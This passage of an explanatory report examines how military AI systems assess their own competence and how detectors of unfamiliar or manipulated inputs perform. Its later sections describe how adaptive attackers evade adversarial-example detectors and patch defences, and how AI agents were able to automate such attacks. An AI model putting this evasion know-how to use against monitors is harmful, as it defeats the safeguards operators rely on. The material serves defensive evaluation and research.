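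Two years later, Planer and Sierchio (2022) reported measured findings in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*. They tested the approach on a simulated car whose neural network estimated the distance to obstacles. They generated 80,000 images in rain, snow, dusk, night and other conditions, and trained the network on half of them. The monitor learned to use the conditions to predict the size of the network's errors and its "strategy", meaning which of several typical patterns of internal activity the network would show. If the network used a pattern in the dark that normally appeared only in sunshine, it was probably handling the image wrongly.

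DARPA's programme used four measures. Coverage, the share of relevant conditions that the monitor identifies, was above 95%. Correctness, how often the monitor predicts the right strategy, was 90%, or 100% when the monitor could forecast a range of likely strategies instead of a single one. Fidelity, how often performance falls within the predicted band, was 80% when the monitor used a summary of a few conditions and 99% when it used the full description. Reliability, which matters most to a commander, is how often the system meets a requirement such as detecting 99% of obstacles in time when it is sunny. Planer and Sierchio define reliability but give no figure.

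These are good results for a car in a simulator, but all the images came from that one simulator, so the test measured how well the monitor sorted kinds of weather it had a chance to learn. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also used simulation, to study an agent trained for combat in the engine of the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers grouped episodes by signals such as the agent's confidence and the riskiness of its situation, and found distinct behaviours that appeared under distinct conditions. This analysis of past episodes helps engineers find an agent's weak spots, but it does not forecast new episodes.

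DARPA's web page *CAML* now marks the programme as complete but gives no results. DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), an entry by the Pentagon's office for operational testing, gives none either. Results from the demonstrations on military platforms would be the best evidence on whether competency statements remain accurate outside a simulator.

### Turning simulated missions into a score

A record of past performance is little help for a mission that nobody has flown. Researchers mostly at the University of Colorado Boulder therefore developed factorized machine self-confidence, which relies more on simulation. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) split a system's competence into five factors: whether the likely outcomes meet the user's standard, whether the planning algorithm is good enough for the task, whether the system's model of the world is accurate,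 whether the system's goals match the user's intent, and how well it has done on similar tasks. They developed ways to compute the first two and discuss the difficulties and possible approaches for the other three. Those three include the accuracy of the model, although a forecast from simulation depends on it entirely.

An early version of the outcome factor scored missions by total reward, the points that a system earns while it learns. Few users could set a sensible minimum score. In the drone experiment described below, visiting a target earned 10 points and each second with battery charge left earned 0.004. The generalized outcome assessment (GOA) replaces points with outcomes that a commander cares about, such as targets visited or battery left.

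The computation starts with many simulated missions. The program sorts their outcomes into classes numbered from worst to best, and the user picks the lowest acceptable class, z\*. If P(z) is the share of simulated missions that end in class z, then

U = sum over classes z ≥ z\* of (z − z\* + 1) × P(z)

L = sum over classes z < z\* of (z\* − z) × P(z)

GOA = (U − L) / (U + L)

U grows with the number of acceptable missions and how far they exceed the minimum, while L grows with the number of failed missions and how far they fall short of it. The score ranges from −1, when all missions fail, to 1, when none fail.

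Suppose the commander's minimum in the valley is for the drone to photograph at least three of four marked stretches of road before its battery runs out. The gateway simulates 500 patrols, and 410 meet the minimum. With only two classes, 1 for failure and 2 for success, z\* is 2, U is 410/500 = 0.82 and L is 90/500 = 0.18. The score is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

The Colorado researchers translate scores into words, calling any score above 0.5 "very good". With two classes, the score equals twice the success rate minus 1, so "very good" means a success rate above 75%. A commander who hears "very good" may not expect nearly one patrol in five to fail.

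The score changes if the gateway counts the stretches of road instead. Suppose 160 patrols photograph all four stretches, 250 photograph three, and the 90 failures photograph two. Then U = (160 × 2 + 250 × 1)/500 = 1.14, L is still 0.18, and the score is 0.73. If the 90 failures photograph nothing, L rises to 0.54 and the score drops to 0.36, which is only "good". The success rate is 82% in both cases. The score is useful because it reflects how bad the failures are, but for the same reason nobody can work out the success rate from it, so the gateway should report both.

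### The drone surveillance experiment

Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, tried the method on a simulated 2.6-kilogram aircraft with a 2.6-metre wingspan, similar to the Raven drones that soldiers launch by hand. The aircraft had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as it could. It planned its path using a neural network that predicted the effects of its control movements. The researchers had trained this network on 40,000 one-minute simulated flights with random controls.

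They simulated 25 missions in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Outcome | Calm air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

On average, the aircraft reached only half a target fewer in wind than in calm air. But the simulated missions almost always reached three targets in calm air, while in wind they reached anywhere from none to four. The assessment of the aircraft's chances of visiting at least three targets was "very good" for calm air and about even for wind. For four targets, it was "very bad" in both. For ending with at least 40% of the battery, it was "very good" in calm air and "very bad" in wind, which could decide whether to launch.

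Verbal ratings can also hide rare failures. In wind, some simulated flights reached their first target only in the last few seconds, yet the assessment for reaching it within 20 seconds was "very good" in both conditions. Twenty-five flights is also a small sample. If the true success rate is 82%, an estimate from 25 flights will often be off by as much as 15 percentage points, while an estimate from 500 will usually be within about 3.5.

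Simulating a set of missions on a laptop with a graphics card took 46.7 seconds on average, while computing the scores from them took 0.0005 seconds. At that rate, simulating 500 one-minute patrols would take about 16 minutes. If simulation time grows in proportion to mission length, 500 patrols of 20 minutes each would take more than five hours. A headquarters could run that overnight, but the gateway on the hillside could not do it between two reports. Conlon and colleagues also point out that a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in midair to wait for a new forecast, because it has to keep moving to stay up.

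The experiment shows that the score responds sensibly to wind, but it included no real flights and did not compare forecasts with what an aircraft then did.

### When the simulator is wrong

Suppose the simulator for the valley assumes calm air, but wind funnels along the road and the drone would succeed in only 55% of patrols. The gateway still reports 82%. Simulating 5,000 patrols instead of 500 makes this forecast look more trustworthy by narrowing its statistical uncertainty from about 3.4 points to 1.1, but the forecast remains 27 points too high.

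A network can learn the simulator from recorded data instead of relying on engineers' assumptions. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) trained such a network on records of random actions, so it isn't tied to any particular task. Given only the starting situation, it predicts the next one, then uses each prediction to make the following one until the mission ends. Many such runs give the probability of each outcome, so an aircraft could report, for example, 80% confidence in reaching its destination within 10 minutes. But small errors can build up over a long mission. If the records contain no wind, the network also has no basis for predicting how wind would affect the mission.

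*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares a learned simulator's predictions with real robot sessions. The researchers ran six robot control programs through the same 90 sessions each, and the simulator generated a video of how each session would go. GPT-5 judged from the videos whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted success rates of the six programs correlated almost perfectly with the real ones (r = 0.983). This is strong evidence that the simulator can rank control programs, but weaker evidence that any single forecast is accurate, because a simulator that added 20 points to every success rate would still have a perfect correlation. The simulator also received the sequence of actions for each session, while forecasting a patrol in advance would require predicting the drone's actions too.

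A few real trials can correct a biased simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some trials both in reality and in simulation, measure the average difference, and add it to the result of the large simulation:

corrected rate = average of the many simulations + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

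Suppose the army flies 20 real patrols and simulates the same 20. The simulator predicts 16 successes, but only 11 patrols succeed. The correction is (11 − 16)/20 = −0.25, and the corrected forecast is 0.82 − 0.25 = 0.57, close to the true 0.55. The uncertainty is much larger because it depends mainly on the 20 pairs. If the simulator's only errors were patrols it predicted would succeed but that failed, a rough 95% interval runs from 38% to 76%. That may be too wide to decide whether to launch, but it isn't misleading, as the original 82% was.

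In their experiments with robot arms, Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials than they would have without the simulator. They also give a case in which the simulation was so far from reality that it did not reduce the number of real trials. Their guarantee requires the real trials to be a random sample of the forecast conditions. Twenty flights over the test range therefore correct the simulator for that range but not for the valley, especially if the opponent has since put up nets or jammers there.

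A forecast that was accurate at launch can become wrong during the mission. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, had a simulated vehicle choose one of three delivery points on a map with craters and dust, then secretly moved the obstacles after ten time steps. During the trip, the vehicle compared its observations with its predictions using a surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose the vehicle forecasts a 60% chance of seeing no craters, 30% of seeing one, 8% of seeing two and 2% of seeing three. If it sees two, the only less likely outcome is three, so the index is 0.02. When the index fell below 0.05, the vehicle ran a new forecast and could change its destination.

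Over 100 attempts per condition, vehicles that updated their forecast made significantly more deliveries than vehicles that kept the first one. When the obstacles did not move, both groups did equally well. But the forecasting model matched the simulated world exactly except for the new obstacles, so each new forecast was about as accurate as possible. A drone that detects the valley wind but forecasts again with a simulator that assumes calm air gains much less.

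### Rules learned from recorded mistakes

Engineers can look for patterns in recorded mistakes to work out which of a patrol's reports the commander should doubt, which a forecast for the whole patrol can't show. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) describes a robot that learned to link what its sensors showed to its navigation failures and then planned around similar places. It had over 80% fewer failures than with earlier planners that did not learn from sensor data in this way. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) similarly uses a memory of verified past answers to estimate whether a language model can handle a question alone or should consult another. The estimates broadly tracked the model's real accuracy. Both methods depend on learning afterwards what went wrong, so in the valley someone must go and find out what actually drove past.

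*Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) gives the mathematics of one such method, error detecting and correcting rules. A detecting rule has the form "if the model reports class A and condition c holds, treat the report as an error". A correcting rule also replaces A with class B. Engineers propose the conditions, which can come from expert knowledge, other models, or contradictions between a model's own labels. For example, if a model labels a car both "Toyota" and "American", at least one label is wrong.

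An algorithm then uses labelled records to choose among the proposed conditions. One version searches for the set that most improves precision (the share of reports that are correct) while limiting the loss of recall (the share of real cases that the model reports). Because conditions overlap, each new one tends to add less than the one before, which lets the algorithm find a good set without trying every combination. The method needs no access to the model's weights, so an army could apply it to a supplier's classifier.

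Suppose 1,000 real vehicles pass the sensors and the gateway makes 1,000 "vehicle" reports, of which 800 are correct. Precision and recall are both 80%. The gateway made 200 of the reports in strong wind, and 120 of those were wrong. If a rule discards "vehicle" reports made in strong wind, 800 reports remain, of which 720 are correct. Precision rises to 90%, but recall falls to 72% because the rule also discards 80 correct reports.

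Shakarian and colleagues prove a formula for the change in precision:

change in precision = K × (error rate when c holds − overall error rate)

where K is the share of reports for which c holds, divided by the share for which it doesn't. Here K = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.10. Precision therefore improves if, and only if, the model errs more often when the condition holds than it does overall. The proof does not assume that the condition, the report and the truth are independent of one another, an assumption that would rarely hold in practice.

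Removing below-average items raises an average. The theorem is useful in practice because it identifies the two numbers engineers need to measure. The rule can only lower recall, and it does so more when it discards a larger share of the correct reports. If missing a tank is worse than raising a false alarm, the gateway might use the rule to send a drone instead of deleting the report.

Correcting an error is harder than detecting one, because a rule can correctly flag a report as suspect without providing a better label. Suppose that of the 200 "vehicle" reports in strong wind, 80 were real vehicles, 70 were decoys and 50 were neither. "Vehicle" is wrong in 120 cases, but "decoy" would be wrong in 130. Suppose also that 425 of the model's 500 existing "decoy" reports, or 85%, are right. Relabelling the 200 reports as decoys would add 70 right ones and 130 wrong ones, and precision for that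 class would fall to 495/700, or 71%. Shakarian and colleagues prove that, in general, precision for the new class cannot rise unless the relabelled cases are correct more often than the reports already in that class.

This helps to explain the earlier experiments they review. In a study that classified movements into five classes, correction did little to improve recall. In another, which predicted sudden rises in metal prices, rules that combined several models had higher recall than single models. In a third, on images, the researchers turned the learned rules into constraints and improved the classifier's performance by retraining it with them. The movement study also found that a small share of the data from a new setting was enough to learn useful rules for it, which is encouraging for an army that can check only a few reports in the field.

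It is less certain that rules learned in one setting will work in another. Shakarian and colleagues call a condition distribution-invariant if it detects errors under every distribution in a chosen set, and they argue that logical contradictions clearly qualify. That seems too strong, because a contradiction proves that at least one of two labels is wrong, but not which one. Suppose a rule discards "vehicle" reports from microphones whenever the geophones classify the same object as light. If rain softens the ground and weakens the vibrations so much that the geophones classify a vehicle as light, the rule will discard a correct report.

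The formula also shows how much change a rule can tolerate. Suppose reports in strong wind are still wrong 60% of the time. If the opponent sends enough decoys to make half of all "vehicle" reports wrong, the wind rule improves precision by only 2.5 points. If 70% of all reports are wrong, those in strong wind are more accurate than average, and the rule lowers precision. In practice, the error rate in strong wind and the overall error rate would both change, and the gateway would need freshly checked reports to determine which is now higher.

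### Metacognitive AI and new deceptions

Metacognition is the psychologists' term for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, whose six authors include Shakarian, argue that it should be a general design principle for AI. They want systems to monitor their own work and to spend more computation where a case is difficult or an error costly. They express this as a sum to minimise:

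total cost = cost of errors + α × cost of computation + β × overhead of the controller

The controller is the part that decides how to handle each case, and α and β set how much computation and overhead count.

Suppose each error carries a penalty of 1 and each unit of computation a penalty of 0.02. A small model uses 1 unit per case and errs in 20% of cases, so its average penalty is 0.22. A large model uses 10 units and errs in 5%, so its average is 0.25. Suppose a controller sends the hardest quarter of cases to the large model, which errs in 10% of them, and the rest to the small model, which errs in 8%. Errors then contribute 0.085 and computation 0.065, for an average of 0.15, so the controller improves on the small model alone if its own overhead adds less than 0.07. This benefit depends on the controller's ability to recognise hard cases. If it sends a random quarter to the large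 model instead, the average penalty is about 0.23, slightly worse than using the small model alone.

Chuprov and colleagues reply to several objections. One is that computation will keep getting cheaper, and they answer that reasoning about uncertainty should make systems more robust at any scale. Another is that a system can simply generate several answers and check them, which they say is often too slow for real-time use. They concede that the monitor itself can be wrong, and they list the study of such failures among the open problems.

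The most important objection for a military network is that a record of past errors contains little information about a new deception. Unlike the weather, an opponent can deliberately look for whatever is missing from the record. Suppose the gateway has correctly identified 990 of 1,000 vehicles on dry days, and the opponent then sends a new kind of decoy on a dry day. If the gateway's memory is organised by topics such as "dry" and "bright", it will match the decoy to those past cases and report 99% accuracy over 1,000 cases. That figure correctly describes past performance but is no guide to whether the gateway will recognise the decoy.

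The case study in *Position* does not answer this objection. It uses federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and a server combines their updates. Four of 20 devices had every training label flipped, and the researchers compared six ways for the server to combine the updates. Two of the six failed to exclude all the corrupted devices in some rounds. The method that learned fastest worked best when it excluded devices that deviated by more than 2.5 standard deviations. The researchers found that threshold by testing several against the same crude attack, so it may not work against an opponent who corrupts only a few labels and stays below it.

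Past experience can still help against deception, because some deceptions recur and some leave physical traces. Engineers can simulate an opponent, as Israelsen and colleagues do in their running example of a delivery robot in hostile surroundings, but the forecast then covers only the behaviour the engineers thought of. A red team, a group that attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses, can add new kinds of mistakes to the record before the opponent causes them. A rule that compares microphone and geophone readings may catch a decoy of unknown design, unless the decoy fools both sensors. The gateway can also report the limits of its record with the score, for example "99% correct on dry days, over 1,000 passages, none of which involved a decoy of this kind".

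## Detecting unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

A classifier can fail on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in its training data, such as the sound of hail on a sensor's casing. It can also fail on inputs that an opponent has built to deceive it. Researchers often test one detector on both problems and report the results side by side. But an opponent who learns of the detector can rework the deception until it passes, which hail cannot do. A high detection rate on hail, snow or odd photographs is therefore weak evidence that a detector will stop an opponent.

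### Detection rates, false alarms and AUROC

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of bad inputs that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that do. Suppose engineers play 100 strange sounds and 1,000 ordinary ones to the gateway, and the alarm goes off for 95 of the strange sounds and 50 of the ordinary ones. The detection rate is 95% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. With a stricter threshold, the alarm might go off for only 70 of the strange sounds and 10 of the ordinary ones, giving rates of 70% and 1%.

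AUROC is the chance that a random bad input scores higher than a random ordinary one. It is also the area under the curve when engineers plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. This makes it useful for comparing scores, but the gateway has to run at one threshold, and the part of the curve where false alarms are rare adds little to the area. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors for jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a language model break its rules), therefore measures detection at false-alarm rates of 5% and 1%. It treats 1% as closer to real use because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

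### What the rates mean for an operator

Suppose the valley's network processes 10,000 inputs a day, of which 10 are deceptive, and the detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

real alarms = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.05 × 9,990 = 499.5

The operators get about 509 alarms a day, or roughly one every three minutes, and fewer than 2% of them are real. Spending a minute on each would take eight and a half hours, and two drones cannot inspect 509 spots a day. An operator who dismisses every alarm without looking will be right more than 98% of the time, so operators learn from experience to ignore the detector.

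Raising the detection rate even to 100% would help little, adding only one real alarm every two days. The false-alarm rate matters much more because it applies to 9,990 inputs instead of 10. If it were 0.1%, the operators would get about ten false alarms a day, and about half of all alarms would be real if the detection rate stayed at 95%. But the detection rate would probably fall, since a stricter threshold also misses more deceptions. At 60%, the operators would get about 16 alarms a day, six of them real, and four deceptions would go undetected.

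An automatic second check can also reduce the load. Suppose every alarm triggers a comparison with another kind of sensor, and this comparison has the same two rates as the first detector and errs independently of it. About 25 false alarms and nine real ones then remain each day, which a person can handle. But if wind causes errors in both checks, the second will fail to remove many of the first detector's false alarms.

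### Energy and distance

The cheapest detector uses the classifier's own confidence and raises an alarm when the largest share is low. But softmax discards useful information, because the shares depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of 12, 10 and 9 give the same shares as 2, 0 and −1, namely 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The energy score keeps the overall level:

energy = −ln(sum of exp(z) over all classes)

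The energy is −12.2 for the first set of scores and −2.2 for the second. Familiar inputs tend to produce higher raw scores and therefore lower energy, so the gateway raises an alarm when the energy is high. If a truck produced the first set and hail the second, the two sounds would have different energies even though their softmax probabilities are the same. Calculating the energy adds almost no computation to running the model. The method misses any unfamiliar sound that produces a high raw score.

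Distance-based detectors look one step earlier, at the row of internal features from which the network computes its raw scores. Engineers record the average μ of these features for each class, and how they vary. A common measure of how far a new input's features f lie from a class is the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where the matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula simply measures each gap in standard deviations. Suppose two features of real vehicles average 10 and 5, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A recording with features 12 and 5 is at distance 1, which is unremarkable. A recording with features 10 and 7 is at distance 4, although it also differs from the average by two units. The gateway computes the distance to the nearest class and raises an alarm if it is large.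 The weakness is that the network learned its features in order to tell vehicles from decoys. If it never needed to distinguish rain from hail, the two may have nearly the same features.

Different scores catch different kinds of unfamiliar input, as Jha points out in *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI*, a set of slides that lists the Army's IoBT work among its projects. Adding the scores can make detection worse. Suppose unfamiliar sounds raise one score by 1 on average and lower another by 1. The sum has the same average for familiar and unfamiliar sounds, so it hides a difference that shows up in each score alone. Jha instead recommends running a separate statistical test on each score and raising an alarm if any test fails. Each test must then be stricter, because five tests with a false-alarm rate of 1% each can together raise false alarms on up to 5% of familiar inputs.

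### Conformal detectors for single inputs

The counting argument behind conformal prediction sets also works for alarms. The engineers keep k familiar recordings out of training and compute a strangeness score for each. For a new recording, the gateway computes

p = (number of kept recordings that score at least as high + 1) / (k + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is below a chosen limit, such as 0.05. With 99 kept recordings, of which two score at least as high as the new one, p is 3/100 = 0.03, so the alarm sounds. For recordings of the same kind as the kept ones, the counting argument limits the false-alarm rate to 5%.

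This guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one. Random numbers used as scores would give a false-alarm rate and a detection rate of about 5% each. The number of recordings also limits how low the false-alarm rate can be set. With 99 recordings, p cannot fall below 0.01, so a gateway that needs a false-alarm rate of 0.1% must have at least 1,000.

*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022), which the US Army helped to fund, scores how unfamiliar a picture is by using a network trained to work out how a picture has been rotated, scaled or shifted. The network learns to do this well for the kinds of picture in its training data but not necessarily for others, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar picture. An unfamiliar picture may give a small error under one transformation by chance, so the method adds up the errors over several random transformations, running the network once for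 each.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, as the familiar images. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector with 20 transformations caught 97% of photographs of house numbers, compared with 56% for a detector that used only the classifier's confidence. But it caught just 51% of photographs from CIFAR-100, which are similar to those in CIFAR-10, and the simpler detector did about as well. Detecting a new type of truck is more like the CIFAR-100 test, because the truck would look similar to familiar vehicles.

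The results were much weaker for sound, which the valley's network relies on. Kaur and colleagues divided 20 classes of sound into four groups, trained a classifier on one group at a time and tested whether the detector recognised sounds from the other three as new. The detector did better than the classifier's confidence on every group, but its average AUROC was only 0.60, compared with 0.55 for the classifier's confidence and 0.5 for random guessing.

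### Conformal detectors for time series

If a camera gets stuck and keeps sending the same image of an empty road, each frame looks normal on its own. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) therefore examines short windows of consecutive data. Its network learns to recognise whether a clip is unaltered, runs backwards, runs at double speed, has its frames shuffled or has its second half reversed. With a stuck camera, all these versions are identical, so the network cannot tell which one it has.

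The method draws n transformations at random, computes a p for each, and combines them with a formula due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. If t is the product of the n values, then

combined p = t × sum of (−ln t)ⁱ / i! for i from 0 to n − 1

Three values of 0.1 would each be too high to raise an alarm at a limit of 0.05. Their product is 0.001, which gives a combined value of 0.032, low enough to raise one. Several mildly suspicious results can therefore together raise an alarm, provided they are independent.

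In tests on simulated driving, the familiar clips showed clear days, and image-editing software produced the fog, snow and darkness in the unfamiliar ones. With windows of 16 frames and 20 values of p, the detector had an AUROC of 0.997 for fog, 0.989 for night and 0.967 for snow. An older detector that examined single frames scored 0.52 for fog, but another single-frame detector scored slightly higher than the new one for snow.

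A medical test used data closer to what the wearable sensors that armies are developing would collect. The detector was given healthy people's walking patterns as familiar data and had to recognise those of patients with nerve diseases as unfamiliar. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.87, depending on window length. For one of the diseases, ALS, it was only 0.69 with the shortest window, compared with 0.78 for a simpler method. The dataset contained only 16 healthy people, and calibration used recordings from five of them.

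The guarantee also covers only one window at a time. To extend it to a long sequence, the gateway would need a new, independent set of familiar recordings for every window. This is impractical, so Kaur and colleagues reuse a fixed set. They warn that the false-alarm rate over a sequence may then exceed the limit, although it matched the limit on average in their tests. If the fixed set contains unusually quiet nights, the gateway will raise too many false alarms every night until someone replaces the set.

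### When the attacker knows about the detector

Kaur and colleagues also tested their single-picture detector on four kinds of adversarial attack, and its AUROC was at least 0.95 on each. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.999 on the kind of attack it had seen in training and 0.78 on another. But all these attacks targeted only the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attacker as one who acts after the defence is completely specified.

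In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven then-recent papers against three attackers. One did not know that the detector existed, one knew its design but not its weights, and one knew everything about it. The attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten. Five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

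One detector, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Its best version caught 81% of stronger attacks that were also not designed to evade it, with a false-alarm rate of 28%. An attack designed with full knowledge of the detector evaded it completely. The attacker had to change the photographs 34% more than without the detector, but people still could not tell them from the originals. Such attacks also worked when the attacker had never seen the detector's weights. When the researchers split the training data between attacker and defender, 98% of these attacks on a different detector succeeded.

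Some detectors had learned irrelevant features of their training data. In the MNIST digits, the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks change them slightly. One detector worked well on the digits for this reason, but it found no difference between clean and manipulated images when tested on small colour photographs. A detector trained on one test range could similarly learn some quirk of the microphones there, and an opponent who knew this could evade the detector just by leaving that quirk unchanged.

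Failed attacks can also be misleading. Another detector, which measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, caught 95% of the uninformed attacks on small photographs. When Carlini and Wagner first tried an informed attack, the detector still caught 60%. It would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there, but they changed their approach and defeated it.

Designers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences that leading conferences had accepted and circumvented them all, although most had passed their designers' adaptive tests. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the designers' own.

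One of the thirteen was a detector that added random noise to a picture and checked how much the classifier's scores moved, on the theory that an adversarial example is less stable than an ordinary picture. Attribution-based confidence rests on a related idea. The designers claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0%, below the detector's false-alarm rate, by making altered pictures that were as stable as ordinary ones.

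Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami of the US Army Research Laboratory developed another defence, combining many networks with different tasks so that if a few made errors, the others could correct them. Its reported accuracy under attack was 57%, but a better attack reduced this to below 5%. Verma later co-wrote a chapter on learning for battlefield networks with Bastian, Jha and colleagues, *Principles of Robust Learning and Inference for IoBTs*, which describes deep learning models as "brittle, untrustworthy, and vulnerable".

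A detector for speech recognition compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full recording's transcript. The attacks fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. The median change to the sound rose only from 41 to 46 units, on a scale of 65,536.

One defence, which used a detector for each class and trained these detectors on adversarial examples, remained partly effective. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its better version was 37% accurate under attack, down from the reported 55%. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could reduce this accuracy much further. But a single classifier trained on adversarial examples with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training, was more robust.

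Combining several weak detectors, as with the scores for unfamiliar sounds, may add little protection against a deliberate opponent. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested this approach against adaptive attacks and found that the combination was not significantly more resilient than its individual parts. An opponent looks for one alteration that gets past every detector, whereas natural interference such as hail affects each score without regard to the others.

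### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that spotting a suspicious picture is easier only to a limited extent than working out what it originally showed. Suppose a detector is robust up to a distance ε, meaning that it accepts an ordinary picture x and labels it correctly, and that for any altered version within ε of x, it either raises an alarm or gives the correct label. Such a detector can be used to build a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within ε/2 of x, without the option of raising an alarm.

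The new classifier receives an altered picture within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts the picture, the classifier uses the detector's label, which is correct. If the detector raises an alarm, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one for a picture that the detector accepts. At least one exists, namely x itself. Any picture the classifier finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for it is correct, and the classifier uses that label.

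This classifier is impractical because searching all nearby pictures with a deep network takes far too much computation. The proof is still useful for checking whether a detector's reported results are plausible. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that data, rather than computing power, seems to limit today's robust classifiers. A detector with extremely strong results would therefore imply a breakthrough in robust classification, even if its designers did not claim one. The proof does not show that robust detectors are impossible, or that a good one would give an army a usable robust classifier.

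He applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, including the Mahalanobis detector, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any yet built. The results for one detector for small photographs implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks for which the best existing classifier reached 30%. Passing the check proves little, because one of the two detectors with plausible results was the noise test whose detection rate Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced to 0%.

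The theorem also implies that detection can cover alterations twice as large as classification can, and the best defences with mathematical guarantees roughly matched that ratio. The proof does not cover patches, because it relies on distances that add up in the usual way, and the size of a patch, which researchers measure by its area, does not add up that way.

### Detectors, patches and AI agents in 2025 and 2026

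Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, designed a detector with adaptive attackers in mind. A second network checks the classifier's label. It is trained on altered pictures that fool the classifier and are also hard for the second network to judge. The researchers then attacked the finished system with full knowledge of it. The table gives results for three sets of pictures and two kinds of attack. In the first kind of attack, which was also used in training, the attacker may change every pixel by a small amount. In the second, which was not used in training, the limit applies to the total change.

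| Pictures | Limit on the attack | AUROC | Detected at 5% false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Each pixel | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total change | 0.65 | 3% | 1% |
| SVHN | Each pixel | 0.81 | 42% | 25% |
| SVHN | Total change | 0.72 | 2% | 2% |
| STL-10 | Each pixel | 0.80 | 47% | 29% |
| STL-10 | Total change | 0.88 | 62% | 47% |

The new detector caught 39 to 47% of fully informed attacks, which is progress over the detectors of 2017 and 2020 that caught none. Detectors based on confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance did much worse in the same study when the researchers attacked them directly within the limit on each pixel. But against the unfamiliar attack on SVHN, a set of house numbers, the new detector was less than half as likely to raise an alarm for a manipulated picture as for an ordinary one, which the AUROC of 0.72 for that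 attack does not show.

If ten of 10,000 daily inputs were manipulated, the detector's 39% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate would produce more than 500 alarms a day, about four of them real. The detector also needs a second network the same size as the classifier, which doubles the computation on the device.

Other recent papers use the same testing standard. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measures joint success, the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and escape detection, which is the figure a commander needs. If an attack fools the classifier 80% of the time and half of those successes escape the detector, its joint success is 40%.

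Patches matter more on a battlefield than invisible changes to pixels, because an opponent can print one and attach it to a vehicle without access to the network's computers. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defences, though a few held up better. One of these uses a large general model to divide pictures into objects, and the attacks left it largely unaffected. Another uses a model with built-in randomness.

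The study's explanation for this robustness is that complex or random models make a good attack difficult to compute. This is less reassuring, because Tramèr and colleagues got past several defences that had seemed strong for the same reason, once they had worked out how to handle the complexity or randomness. A large segmentation model would also be difficult to run on a small gateway. Some defences are mathematically proven to stop any patch within stated limits, but an opponent could use a patch outside those limits.

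According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Adversarial training has survived repeated testing, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not carry over well from one kind of attack to another.

Attacks used to require scarce expertise. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attempt them. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of real research defences, whose code is messier. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. These figures date from March 2025. AI agents have since become much better at programming, so the figures probably understate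 what agents can do now. Engineers can use such agents to test a detector before they deploy it, but an opponent who obtains the software can also use them to look for weaknesses.

### What detectors can still do

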